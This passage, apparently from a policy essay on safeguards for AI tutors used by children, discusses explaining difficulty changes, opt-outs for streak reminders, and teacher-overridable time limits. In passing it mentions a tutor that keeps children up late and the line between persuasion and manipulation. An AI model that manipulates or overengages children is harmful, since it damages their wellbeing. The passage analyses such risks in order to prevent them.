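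A change of difficulty is easier to challenge when the AI tutor gives the reason for it. The European Commission treats openness as one of the things that separate persuasion from manipulation, and the adult tutors who set practice goals gave more weight to recommendations that came with reasons. It is not known whether reasons help children learn, and a poorly worded reason could backfire. "This one is easier because you're struggling" is a judgement of Leila, whereas "The last three took a lot of tries, so here is one with smaller numbers" describes the work, and she can reply that she would rather have the harder one.

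Opt-outs would suit streak reminders as well as compliments. They protect only students who find the setting, so a company should report how many students use it.

Stopping points are the least tested of these safeguards. The Department for Education wants default time limits that students can't bypass but teachers can override, recording why. A limit would have reduced the harm from a tutor that keeps children up late. It could also have cut sessions short for students in Taipei, where the group that learned more spent longer on each module. A tutor can make a limit less disruptive by stopping between problems, saving the student's place and giving a warning a few minutes before.
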